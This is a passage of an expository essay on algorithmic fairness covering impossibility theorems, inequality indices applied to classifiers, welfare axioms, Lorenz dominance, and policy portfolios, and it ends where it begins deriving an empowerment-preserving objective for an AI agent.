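Two papers from 2026 claim that the problem goes beyond particular combinations of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness. They treat a criterion as a function of people's data whose average should be the same in both groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, we can always construct a new criterion that an algorithm violates, no matter how many it already satisfies. Unlike the theorems about COMPAS, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

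The theorem shows that a finite checklist can't prove that two groups have the same data. An undetected difference amounts to unfairness only if every difference between groups is unfair, which is hard to accept. The people in Hedden's two rooms have different coins, and if one group is also taller on average, the groups would fail a criterion of equal average height. In practice, a short checklist may also reveal most of the difference. In the paper's experiment with COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure.

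*No-Free-Fairness* (Than 2026) studies a single criterion, equal average error in two groups, and compares the groups by the ratio of their errors. If no rule can get below 20 percent error for one group, equal error requires at least 20 percent for the other, even if a rule could reach 5 percent there. A program that only had to equalize errors could do so by adding errors for the group that is easier to predict. This is the same defect as reducing inequality by destroying a rich person's income. Than also shows that a model too simple to represent one group's behaviour can produce unequal errors, however much data it has.

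Another of Than's theorems concerns perfectly clean data, for which an error-free rule exists. It proves only that, in the worst case, the average ratio of errors is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equal errors, so this bound doesn't rule out equality, though the paper presents the theorem as proof that learning from a finite sample creates disparity even when the data are clean.

### Loosening the criteria

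Other researchers look for weaker conditions that can be met at the same time. One approach is to require that the scores be calibrated and that the decisions based on them have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows exactly when this is possible and gives an algorithm for finding the most accurate score that meets both requirements.

The two groups of 300 can illustrate this. Suppose people in the group with the higher base rate score either 0.78 or 0.27, and people in the other group score either 0.47 or 0.09. If these are the fractions who reoffend, the scores are calibrated in both groups. A cutoff of 0.4 for everyone can then give both groups a miss rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.2, although their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. This is consistent with the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare average scores, because reoffenders in the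 two groups still have different averages. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's result, because the predictive values differ (0.78 and 0.47). But it works only because the scores depend on which group a person is in, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) instead weakens calibration to a criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, which is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates outside trivial cases. Someone who values calibration for what a judge can learn from an individual score would still have to decide whether Spanning is enough.

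A third possibility is to keep the criteria but allow small deviations from them. According to davidhoze's blog post *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, Bell and colleagues tested five real datasets in 2023 and found many models that met several supposedly incompatible criteria with a tolerance of 2 to 10 percent.

Chouldechova's identity suggests why this can work. At the COMPAS base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the identity allows predictive values of 63 and 57 percent, miss rates of 33 and 27 percent, and false positive rates of 41 and 35 percent. No gap is larger than six percentage points, though whether a model can achieve these rates depends on the data. At base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the same predictive values and miss rates would put the false positive rates 26 points apart. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore matters much more for some pairs of groups than for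 others.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the minimum gap for another pair of criteria, equal selection rates and equal error rates. For yes-or-no decisions, we can measure how informative the labels are by taking the fraction of reoffenders labeled high risk and subtracting the false positive rate. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least this measure times the difference in base rates. In the two groups of 300 with equal error rates, 70 percent of reoffenders are labeled high risk and the false positive rate is 20 percent, so the measure is 0.5. The base rates differ by 0.3, which makes the minimum 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The labels mark 45 percent of one group as high risk and 30 percent of the other, so the total gap equals the minimum.

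Attempts to reduce such gaps don't always succeed. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common software tool that adjusts each group's decision cutoff after a model has been trained, using eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending and education. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the initial gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cutoffs using data the model had not seen during training.

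## Can an inequality index measure the unfairness of an algorithm?

An algorithm either satisfies a fairness criterion or doesn't. When groups have different base rates, most real algorithms fail at least one criterion, so a designer often has to choose the least unfair of several unfair algorithms. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, suggested measuring unfairness with the indices economists use for income inequality. The designer picks a benefit function, which assigns a number to what each person gets from the algorithm's decision, and then calculates how unequal those numbers are.

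### Turning decisions into benefits

Speicher and colleagues consider classifiers, algorithms that here give each person a label of 1 or 0. A label of 1 is the desirable one, such as approval for a loan. The data also contain a true label for what the person deserves, such as whether they would repay. The benefit is

b = predicted label − true label + 1

People who get the label they deserve have a benefit of 1. Someone wrongly refused (a false negative) has 0, and someone wrongly accepted (a false positive) has 2. Adding 1 avoids negative benefits, which many inequality indices can't handle.

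Their example has ten people in three groups, and two classifiers, C₁ and C₂. C₁ wrongly refuses two people and wrongly accepts two, so two people have a benefit of 0, two have 2 and six have 1. The generalized entropy index at α = 2 is half the squared coefficient of variation. The benefits have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.4, so the index is 0.2. C₂ makes three errors of each kind and its index is 0.3, making it the more unfair classifier.

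### The borrowed axioms

The argument for using these indices is that their axioms also seem reasonable for unfairness. Speicher and colleagues adopt anonymity, the population principle, the principle of transfers, and the condition that the index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. They add decomposability to separate unfairness between groups from unfairness within them.

They also cite Shorrocks as having shown that generalized entropy is the only differentiable family that satisfies the population principle and scale invariance. This leaves out decomposability, without which the average of two indices in the family would also qualify. The omission makes the family seem to follow from two modest conditions, when it depends on wanting to split total inequality by group. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) includes decomposability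 in its list of Shorrocks's axioms.

The axioms don't determine α either. The experiments by Speicher and colleagues all use α = 2, which gives no extra weight to transfers among the worst off.

The choice of α can change which algorithm counts as fairer. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly recommendation systems show users different suppliers' products. On a set of beer reviews, with one of the paper's two underlying recommendation models, a method called FairRec was fairer to breweries than one called ElasticRank at α = 0.5 (0.82 against 0.89, where lower is fairer), but less fair at α = 2 (1.95 against 1.56).

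### Fairness between groups and fairness overall

A group's mean benefit under this function is 1 plus the fraction of the group accepted minus the fraction who deserved to be. Wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances therefore cancel out. C₂ wrongly refuses one member of the smallest group and wrongly accepts the other, so their mean benefit is 1. The other two groups also average 1, so the between-group part of C₂'s unfairness is zero. For C₁ it is 0.025. A designer who looked only at differences between groups would therefore choose C₂, although its total unfairness is 0.3 and C₁'s is 0.2.

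Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among the classifiers that meet some accuracy requirement, one has the lowest total unfairness. If another of them has a lower between-group part, its within-group part must be higher by more than that difference, because otherwise its total would be at least as low. Minimizing one part can therefore raise the total, by an amount that depends on the data.

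Their experiments used the Adult data, which cover 44,434 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the COMPAS data, which cover 5,786 defendants, to predict who will reoffend within two years. In COMPAS, the desirable label is a prediction that someone won't reoffend. Three standard models had accuracies of 65 to 67 percent on COMPAS and total unfairness of 0.134 to 0.151.

The researchers then varied the fraction of people the models refused. With logistic regression on COMPAS, total unfairness rose to almost 0.6, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. They also applied an existing method for equalizing false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily. At some settings total unfairness was higher than with no constraint, even though the between-group part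 had fallen.

Group differences can be important even when the between-group part is small. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, all of whom deserve a loan, and a bank wrongly refuses 10 in one group and 30 in the other. Total unfairness is 0.125 and the between-group part is 0.008, about 6 percent of the total, although people in one group are three times as likely to be refused. Each person is either refused or accepted, so benefits vary a great deal within both groups, and this variation accounts for most of the total.

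The between-group share also depends on how finely we divide people. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing people by both race and sex can't give a smaller between-group share than dividing them by race alone. If every person were a separate group, all the unfairness would be between groups.

### How much depends on the benefit function

The same framework can represent older fairness criteria if we change the benefits. Equal accuracy corresponds to a benefit of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and statistical parity to 1 for being accepted and 0 for being refused. These benefits give the following results for C₁ and C₂ at α = 2.

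| Benefit | Total, C₁ | Total, C₂ | Between groups, C₁ | Between groups, C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label − true label + 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 1 if the label is correct | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 if accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Every row uses the same index and the same decisions, but C₂ is fairer between groups than C₁, equally fair, or less fair, depending on the benefit function. The conflict between fairness criteria remains, because designers who disagree about the criterion will now disagree about the benefit function.

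The choice of benefit function can also change how classifiers rank on total unfairness. Suppose that, among ten people, one classifier wrongly refuses three and another wrongly accepts five, and they make no other errors. With the benefit function of Speicher and colleagues, the first scores 0.214 and the second 0.056. If benefit depends only on whether the decision is correct, the scores are 0.214 and 0.5, so the ranking reverses even though the index is the same.

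Even adding 1 involves a judgement. Jin and colleagues generalize the benefit to a(predicted label − true label) + c, and require c − a to be at least 1, which excludes the original function. They base their guidance for choosing a and c on how accurately a sample can estimate the index, not on what people deserve. In the example with three wrongful refusals and five wrongful acceptances, the ranking reverses once c is more than about nine times a.

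When a is 1, the variance is 0.21 and 0.25 for any c. We should therefore prefer a translation-invariant index if the zero point of the benefits is arbitrary, but Speicher and colleagues use a family of scale-invariant indices.

Their function can also favour accepting everyone. About a quarter of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. A classifier that labels everyone a high earner has an unfairness of 0.031, although it is wrong about three quarters of the time, while one that labels nobody a high earner is right about three quarters of the time but has an unfairness of 0.167. Undeserved acceptances raise the mean benefit, which makes the remaining gaps smaller relative to it. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove that the fairest classifier can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

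Another difficulty is that the mean log deviation, the index whose within-group part is easiest to interpret, cannot be used here. Everyone who is wrongly refused has a benefit of zero, and a single zero makes the index infinite.

Li and colleagues have the same problem with suppliers whose products never appear, so they add a trillionth of the mean to every value. Doing this for the classifier with three wrongful refusals would give a mean log deviation of 8.0, while adding a millionth of the mean would give 3.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score at α = 0 is sensitive to the amount added.

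### Does anonymity suit a complaint about groups?

Anonymity makes sense for incomes if we only want to know how unequal they are. But people who object to discrimination care who is disadvantaged. The bank in the example wrongly refuses 10 people in one group and 30 in the other, but total unfairness would still be 0.125 if it wrongly refused 20 in each. The total is therefore the same for a bank that disadvantages one group and a bank that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

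The between-group part distinguishes them, but it is anonymous in another way, since swapping two groups of equal size leaves it unchanged. Someone who thinks that errors against a historically oppressed group are worse than the same errors against a privileged one would have to give the groups different weights. When the groups differ in size, the result can be even harder to accept. Speicher and colleagues describe two groups that contain 70 and 30 percent of the people whose true label is 0. They count a correct label as 1 and a false positive as 0. If the false positive rate is 80 percent in the larger group and 60 percent in the smaller one, between-group unfairness is 0.06. If the rates are reversed, so that the smaller group has the higher rate, it is only 0.04.

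The index takes group size into account, which its proponents present as an improvement on measures that don't. But the same gap in error rates then counts as less unfair when the minority has the higher rate than when the majority does. A minority could reasonably object that having fewer members doesn't make their complaints weaker.

A designer can report both the between-group and within-group parts of the index and give priority to the first. Speicher and colleagues accept that there may be legal or social reasons to do so, but those reasons come from outside the axioms. Anonymity is a good axiom for measuring how unequally an algorithm treats individuals, but it is too restrictive for judging whether the algorithm discriminates.

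### Welfare axioms for groups

A lower inequality score can also result from making some people worse off. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, avoids this by applying axioms to overall welfare instead of inequality. Each group has a number, such as its average benefit, and the problem is to combine these numbers into one. Raising a group's number must raise the result, and it must not matter which group has which number, provided its population share moves with it. Groups with the same number in both options must not affect the comparison, and neither must multiplying all the numbers by a common factor. With continuity and two conditions on units, only the power means remain:

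M = (Σ w s^p)^(1/p)

Here s is a group's number, w is its share of the population, and the sum is over all groups. At p = 0 the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean. If the numbers are benefits, the principle of transfers requires p to be at most 1. In that case M is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, with ε = 1 − p.

Machine learning usually minimizes losses, such as error rates, so Cousins also defines "malfare", which combines harms in the same way but requires p to be at least 1. Making one group worse off can never lower malfare, so minimizing malfare removes the incentive to equalize groups by adding errors.

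Counting harms can still rank models differently from counting benefits. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Model X has error rates of 10 and 50 percent, and model Y has 32 percent in both groups. Y is better on both measures, with lower malfare at p = 2 (0.32 against 0.36) and a higher geometric mean of the accuracies (0.68 against 0.67). If every error rate halves, Y still has lower malfare, but X has the higher geometric mean (0.844 against 0.840).

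Cousins proves that no linear conversion of losses into benefits makes the two approaches agree, except under the plain average or the rule that depends only on the worst-off group. One linear conversion subtracts losses from a constant, but the constant is arbitrary, and as it grows the result approaches the plain average.

Cousins concludes that we should work with losses directly. This avoids inventing a benefit function, but a loss that is convenient for training a model may not measure harm well. In an experiment on the Adult data with five racial groups, Cousins divided each group's loss by its proportion of high earners, which is a judgement about what should count. Raising p from 1 to 32 generally increased the losses of the white and Asian groups and reduced those of the others. The large Black group gained first, and the much smaller Native American group gained at higher values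 of p. The gains were less reliable on new data, especially for the smallest groups, some of which had only about 400 people.

### Groups as parties to a bargain

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) take their axioms from bargaining theory. Several groups have to share one model, and if they can't agree, they all get a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. For each group, the researchers calculate the fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieves. They then choose the model that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

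With two groups, this is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other model is better for one group without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry.** The names of the groups don't matter.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the units in which one group's losses are measured doesn't matter.
- **Individual monotonicity.** If more models become available and the other group's best possible result stays the same, a group doesn't end up worse off.

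With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four, so the researchers modify the last axiom and add another.

This scale invariance is stronger than the axiom for incomes, because each group's losses can be multiplied by a different number. The solution therefore can't depend on whether a reduction in one group's loss is larger than a reduction in another's.

For example, when the task was to predict North Dakota workers' incomes from their ages, the possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. A common rule, which minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's best possible result, gave non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74 percent. The new rule gave each group 57 percent of its possible improvement.

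Han and colleagues regard the equal percentages as fairer. But if the possible improvements are 1 unit for a white worker and 10 for a non-white worker, switching from the common rule to theirs makes each white worker about 1.3 units better off and each non-white worker 2.5 units worse off. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally for everyone could prefer the common rule. This disagreement resembles the one over relative and absolute inequality. It arises often, since the two groups' possible improvements were within about 25 percent of each other in only 27 percent of 400 comparisons using census data from all 50 states.

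Han and colleagues describe the axioms as a guide and don't claim that their solution is always best. Users decide which conditions matter in their setting, then adopt the solution that follows. For example, users who value a stronger form of monotonicity more than scale invariance should equalize absolute gains instead.

### Tracing a gap to its sources

Other researchers explain where unfairness comes from once someone has chosen how to measure it. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use the Shapley value to divide the gap between two groups among a model's features. The contributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the gap. In census income data, they found with most versions of their method that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

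This can help designers decide what to change. If a feature raises both groups' acceptance rates, but men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If the feature helps men and hurts women, reducing its influence makes women better off. But the method can't show whether working hours are a legitimate reason for a difference. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues say that choosing among the fairness criteria is a matter of ethical values.

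### What would justify a benefit function?

Researchers now apply inequality indices to many kinds of benefit. *Fairboard* (2026) uses seven of them to measure how evenly a medical model's performance is distributed across patients. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) apply the Gini coefficient to categories of images, and find that "cat" is the category most vulnerable to manipulated images in 76 percent of the models they tested on one dataset. The moral argument for the principle of transfers requires someone who can have a complaint, such as a patient with an inaccurate diagnosis, so when the coefficient is applied to categories of images it measures only spread.

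When the benefits do belong to people, a designer has to justify the size assigned to each benefit as well as the order. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that a fairness criterion determines only the order and that the values depend on the context. Measured consequences, such as money or days in custody, are better than labels because they have a meaningful zero. But the designer still has to choose between measuring harms and measuring benefits. Someone who spends 100 days of a year in custody also spends 265 days free, and a scale-invariant index can rank two courts differently depending on which number it uses. If defendants object to being locked up, that is a reason to count days in custody.

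It also matters what each person is owed. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, discuss Australia's child care subsidy, which would come to about 1,275 Australian dollars a month per family if divided equally among families, or 896 per child if divided equally among children. A function that states how much each family needs could settle which division is fairer. But they also prove that any equal division gives everyone exactly what they need under some need function, because the function can define each person's need as what they received. A need function can therefore justify a division only if evidence independent of that division supports the function.

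Designers may not have to agree on exact values. In the example with three wrongful refusals and five wrongful acceptances, suppose that a wrongful refusal is worth 0 and a correct decision is worth 1. At α = 2, the classifier with five wrongful acceptances is fairer whenever a wrongful acceptance is worth between 0.21 and 4.79. At the lower end, the ranking changes only if being wrongly accepted is almost as bad for the person as being wrongly refused. That may be true of a loan the borrower can't repay, and data on what happens to borrowers who default could help show whether it is. It is much less plausible for a defendant whom a court releases by mistake, though the benefit function leaves out the harm to any victims of a later crime.

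## Can an AI objective leave some comparisons undecided?

An economist who finds that two Lorenz curves cross can publish both and leave the comparison open. But a program that hands out money, clinic visits or attention has to choose an option, even if that option is to change nothing. It therefore needs an objective that ranks enough options to guide its choice, and a rule for choosing among those left unranked.

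### Levelling down

A program that minimizes an inequality index may destroy a rich person's income or even make everyone poorer. It would choose (1, 1, 1, 1) over C = (3, 5, 5, 7), although everyone has less than in C. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the usual ways of enforcing group fairness also level down, causing avoidable harm to everyone.

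An egalitarian can reply that (1, 1, 1, 1) is better in one respect, its equality, and still worse overall. A person can coherently hold this position, but it doesn't help a program whose objective includes only equality.

Developers often try to fix this by maximizing the total minus a penalty for inequality, which works only while the penalty is small. If the penalty is the standard deviation multiplied by β, C scores 20 − 1.41β and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4, so once β is above about 11.3 the program prefers (1, 1, 1, 1), which is worse for everyone. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) prove that this can happen in systems that recommend users to one another, such as dating apps. They construct cases in which a large enough penalty leaves every user worse off than a welfare function would, and everyone's utility approaches zero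 as the penalty grows.

A program can avoid levelling down by maximizing a welfare function that rises whenever anyone gains, such as the equally distributed equivalent. Generalized Lorenz dominance also ranks C above (1, 1, 1, 1), because the poorest person has more in C, and the poorest two, the poorest three and all four each have a larger total. This ranking doesn't require anyone to choose ε.

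### Using dominance as a filter

A program can use generalized Lorenz dominance to discard options. Suppose C is unavailable, and the program has to choose among the four options in this table.

| Option | Poorest person | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 6, 6, 7) | 1 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| B = (3, 3, 4, 10) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| D = (2, 5, 6, 9) | 2 | 7 | 13 | 22 |
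| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

D dominates A, and A, B and D all dominate (1, 1, 1, 1). The program discards A and (1, 1, 1, 1) and keeps B and D, whose curves cross. Any inequality-averse judge who prefers more income to less likes D at least as much as A, so no such judge can object to this step.

Filtering by Lorenz dominance can remove almost all the options. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a series of two-way decisions determines how much each of two groups gets. With ten decisions, one group can get any whole number x from 0 to 1,023, and the other gets 1,023 − x. A filter based on the Pareto principle keeps all 1,024 outcomes, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other. Lorenz dominance keeps only (511, 512) and (512, 511), because the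 total is fixed and these are the most equal splits. When more equality means a smaller total, more options remain, and Michailidis and colleagues note that their number can in theory also grow exponentially.

They apply the filter to planning a public transport line in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They sort neighbourhoods into two to ten groups by house price, and score each plan by how much of each group's travel demand it meets. A single neural network learns many undominated plans, and a decision-maker picks one after training.

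But the filter keeps some plans that Michailidis and colleagues consider unfair. Neither of the outcomes (8, 0) and (3, 4) dominates the other, because (8, 0) has the larger total and (3, 4) has the larger minimum. One version of their algorithm handles such cases by dividing the highest total it has found equally, which here gives (4, 4). When it needs room for new examples to learn from, it removes the stored ones furthest from that point. Ignoring some rescaling, (3, 4) is 1 unit away and (8, 0) is 5.7 units away, so (8, 0) is removed first. Most people would probably agree with this preference, but it doesn't follow from Lorenz dominance. The designers stipulated it in a part of the program that manages memory, where a city planner is unlikely to look for a value judgement.

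### Fair rankings for users and producers

Do and colleagues apply the same idea to recommender systems, which show each user a ranked list of items such as songs. A user's utility depends on how much they value the items near the top of their list. A producer's utility is the exposure their item gets across all the lists. Promoting little-known producers usually lowers users' utility. A set of rankings is Lorenz-efficient if no other set gives one side a better generalized Lorenz curve and the other side a curve that is at least as good.

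Nobody could list every possible combination of rankings and compare them. Do and colleagues instead maximize a welfare function:

W = (1 − λ) Σ ψ(utility of each user) + λ Σ ψ(utility of each producer)

Here ψ has the same form as in Atkinson's welfare function, with separate inequality aversions for users and producers, and λ sets the weight of producers. If both sides have some weight and both inequality aversions are positive, the result is Lorenz-efficient. The algorithm starts with the rankings that give users the highest total utility. At each step it calculates how much a small gain for each user or producer would raise welfare, re-sorts every list accordingly, and mixes the new lists with the old ones, so that each user has some probability of seeing each list. Each step needs only one sort per user.

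Varying these three parameters doesn't produce every Lorenz-efficient ranking. A follow-up, *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022), describes how to generate all such rankings with functions that weight people by rank.

Do and colleagues tested their method on the listening histories of 1,900 Last.fm users, comparing it with a widely recommended method that gives producers exposure in proportion to how much users value their items. In one case, their rankings dominated those of the proportional method for users and producers alike, so the filter can exclude rankings that the proportional method would produce. They also compared their method with one that aims at equal exposure, and the result depended on how they measured inequality of exposure. Their own method gave users more utility at moderate and low levels of inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient,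 but the equal-exposure method did best when they used the standard deviation, which that method was designed to reduce.

Another experiment, with 13,000 Twitter users, shows how much the filter can leave undecided. The task was to recommend people who were likely to follow each other. With no inequality aversion, the worst-off tenth of users had a combined utility of 120, out of a total of about 17,000. With ε at 6, the worst-off tenth had 280, but the total was only 6,400. Everyone else lost about 67 units for each unit that the worst-off tenth gained. The two curves cross, so neither outcome dominates the other, and Do and colleagues leave the choice to whoever runs the system. They also note that the method relies on comparing different people's utilities, which platforms can only estimate from signals such as clicks and likes.

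### A short menu of policies

Even when many options remain, a small set of them may contain a nearly optimal policy for every welfare function in some family. Such a set is called a portfolio. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) use portfolios to decide where to place pharmacies. They say this helps to "get around the 'choice' of p", a parameter that sets how much weight the groups with the longest journeys get. Planners can then discuss specific locations instead of the value of p.

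In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) do the same for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. Their family consists of Atkinson's equally distributed equivalents, where p = 1 − ε. If the required accuracy is 0.9, then for every ε from zero to infinity, the portfolio contains a policy whose equivalent is at least 90 percent of the best achievable.

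If A and B are the only options, keeping B alone is enough. A judge with ε below about 0.03 slightly prefers A, but for that judge B is worth at least 99.9 percent as much as A. Dominance requires keeping both.

The algorithm starts with a very low p, at which the best policy is also good enough for every lower p, including for a judge who cares only about the worst-off group. It then finds how far p can rise before that policy might fall below 90 percent of the best, adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats until p reaches 1. It can check a whole interval with one comparison because every policy's equivalent and the best equivalent both rise with p. If the policy's equivalent at the lower end is at least 90 percent of the best equivalent at the upper end, the policy is good enough everywhere in between. If not, the algorithm halves the interval and tries again.

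The number of policies needed depends on the accuracy and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of groups. With a ratio of 10 and an accuracy of 0.9, the proof gives an upper limit of about 45 policies. The experiments never used more than ten. The table shows the lowest fraction of the best achievable value across all tested values of p for two of the experiments.

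| Policies in the portfolio | Aid after a disaster | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The disaster example is a simulation with 12 groups of neighbourhoods and 10,000 candidate policies. The other example uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian organization that decides each week which participants in its maternal health programme should get a call from a health worker. There, one policy out of 200 achieved at least 92 percent of the best value for every p, while a policy picked at random averaged 48 percent. This is the best argument for portfolios, because it suggests that ARMMAN's staff could debate inequality aversion at length and gain very little.

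### What "nearly optimal" can hide

A 10 percent drop in the equally distributed equivalent can mean a large loss for one person. At ε = 1, (2, 5, 5, 7) is worth just over 90 percent as much as (3, 5, 5, 7), although the poorest person has a third less and nobody has gained. The tolerance can also leave out the option a judge prefers. Someone who uses the welfare function behind the Gini coefficient prefers A to B but values B at 94 percent of A, so a portfolio with an accuracy of 0.9 could offer this person only B.

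The family of welfare functions matters even more. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which two people must share a fixed cost. If planners minimize a weighted sum of the two people's costs, it is always optimal to put the whole cost on whoever has the smaller weight. A portfolio of two solutions, each putting the whole cost on a different person, therefore contains an optimal solution for every choice of weights. But it leaves out the equal split, which any inequality-averse judge who treats the two people alike would choose.

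A portfolio can also have less obvious omissions. Suppose planners can place a pharmacy so that three neighbourhoods travel (18, 0, 0), (8, 8, 8) or (10, 7, 2) kilometres. The second option minimizes both the longest journey and the sum of the two longest, and the first minimizes the total. A portfolio for those three criteria would leave out (10, 7, 2). But someone who counts the longest journey twice and the others once gets totals of 36, 32 and 29, and so prefers the missing option. In *Balancing Notions of Equity*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) prove that such gaps can become very large as the number of people grows. They also show that if the family of criteria includes every way of weighting costs by rank, some problems have no small portfolio, even if the planners accept solutions several times worse than the best.

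Anonymity causes another omission. If one policy gives two groups (8, 2) and another gives them (2, 8), every power mean gives the two policies the same score, so the portfolio needs only one of them. It will contain whichever one the optimizer happens to find. The group that would have received 8 under the other policy may never learn that that policy was possible.

### Portfolios of language models

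In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build portfolios of language models. The family here is every weighting of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so it represents disagreement about what makes a good answer rather than about inequality. In one experiment with four qualities, they started with a grid of 14,911 weightings, trained models for only 11 or 12, and kept five models. The largest portfolios they report for their other three tasks had three, four and six models.

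The theory alone would not have predicted such short menus. The guaranteed maximum grows exponentially with the number of qualities, and is about 86 million for four qualities with fairly loose tolerances (0.1 and 0.01 in their formula). Developers therefore have to build a portfolio to find out whether it is small enough to use.

The paper also shows why people may find it easier to choose among finished policies than to choose weights. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two qualities gave almost the same answer as a model with all the weight on one of them, although someone choosing equal weights would probably expect a compromise. The portfolio included a model with weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, whose answer differed from both extremes.

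### Who makes the final choice

Neither method determines which of the remaining options a program should choose. If the program has to act alone, its developers must give it a tie-break, which can determine the choice almost entirely. Suppose the program picks the undominated option with the highest total, which is D in the example. An option with the highest total can be dominated only by another with the same total, so the program would reach the same total if it ignored dominance. In practice it would be maximizing the total, even if it were described as respecting many views of fairness. If it instead picks the option that gives the most to the poorest person, it picks B and follows the view that only the worst-off matter.

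Choosing at random isn't neutral either. B and D each have a one-half chance of being chosen, but if a developer adds three slight variants of D that also survive the filter, the chance of choosing D or one of its variants rises to four fifths.

Repeated choices can leave a program with a worse option than it started with. Suppose it has D and may swap its current option for any that is not worse. It can swap D for B and later B for A, since neither option in each swap dominates the other. But A is worse than D by every welfare function in the family. The program can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and rejecting any option that one of them dominates. Or it can keep its current option unless another dominates it, but then whoever sets the starting point decides between B and D.

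Defenders of dominance and portfolios can accept all this and still say that the remaining choice is smaller and that people can now make it. An official who has never heard of ε can look at B and D and decide whether one more unit for the poorest person is worth two fewer in total. This argument is convincing for choosing the site of a pharmacy. But a recommender system re-ranks lists for thousands of users all day, and nobody can approve each one. Its operators would have to compare a few sets of results once and fix the parameters accordingly. They would still be stipulating the parameters, but with more information than if they picked ε without seeing its effects.

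The size of the remaining choice depends on how much the options differ, not on how many there are. The Twitter experiment would leave a hard choice even if only two rankings survived, while fifty nearly identical policies would leave almost none. Since a problem usually has several valid portfolios, researchers could give different portfolios to different panels and compare the policies they choose. If each affected group fares about equally well whichever portfolio the panel saw, the remaining choice is small enough to delegate. If the outcomes differ a lot, whoever generated the portfolio has made part of the decision.

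Researchers should also test a portfolio on judges outside the family it was built for. In a similar test, Kim and colleagues (2026) evaluated portfolios built from four qualities on weightings of all nineteen in the dataset and found only a moderate loss. A portfolio built for Atkinson's family needs this kind of test with rank-weighted functions, which fitted most of the French respondents' views better. The test should report how much the worst-affected group loses when a judge can choose only from the portfolio.

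## How far do axioms determine an objective for human power?

A portfolio leaves the final choice of objective to people. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead try to derive a complete objective, mostly from axioms, for an AI agent that acts on its own. The agent, which they call a robot, tries to preserve and increase people's power to reach their goals and to distribute that power fairly. It has a list of goals each person might have, a model of how the person would pursue each one, and a model of how the world responds, but it doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants.

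The derivation starts with one person's capability to reach one goal. It then combines the person's capabilities into their power, combines everyone's power at one moment, and aggregates the result over time and uncertain futures.

### Attaining one goal

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a certain door is open. A person's capability C for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if they can't reach it. Otherwise C may depend only on how likely different courses of events are, and specifically on the capabilities the person might have at the next step. With continuity and an independence axiom, this gives

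C(now) = F(average of f(C(next)))

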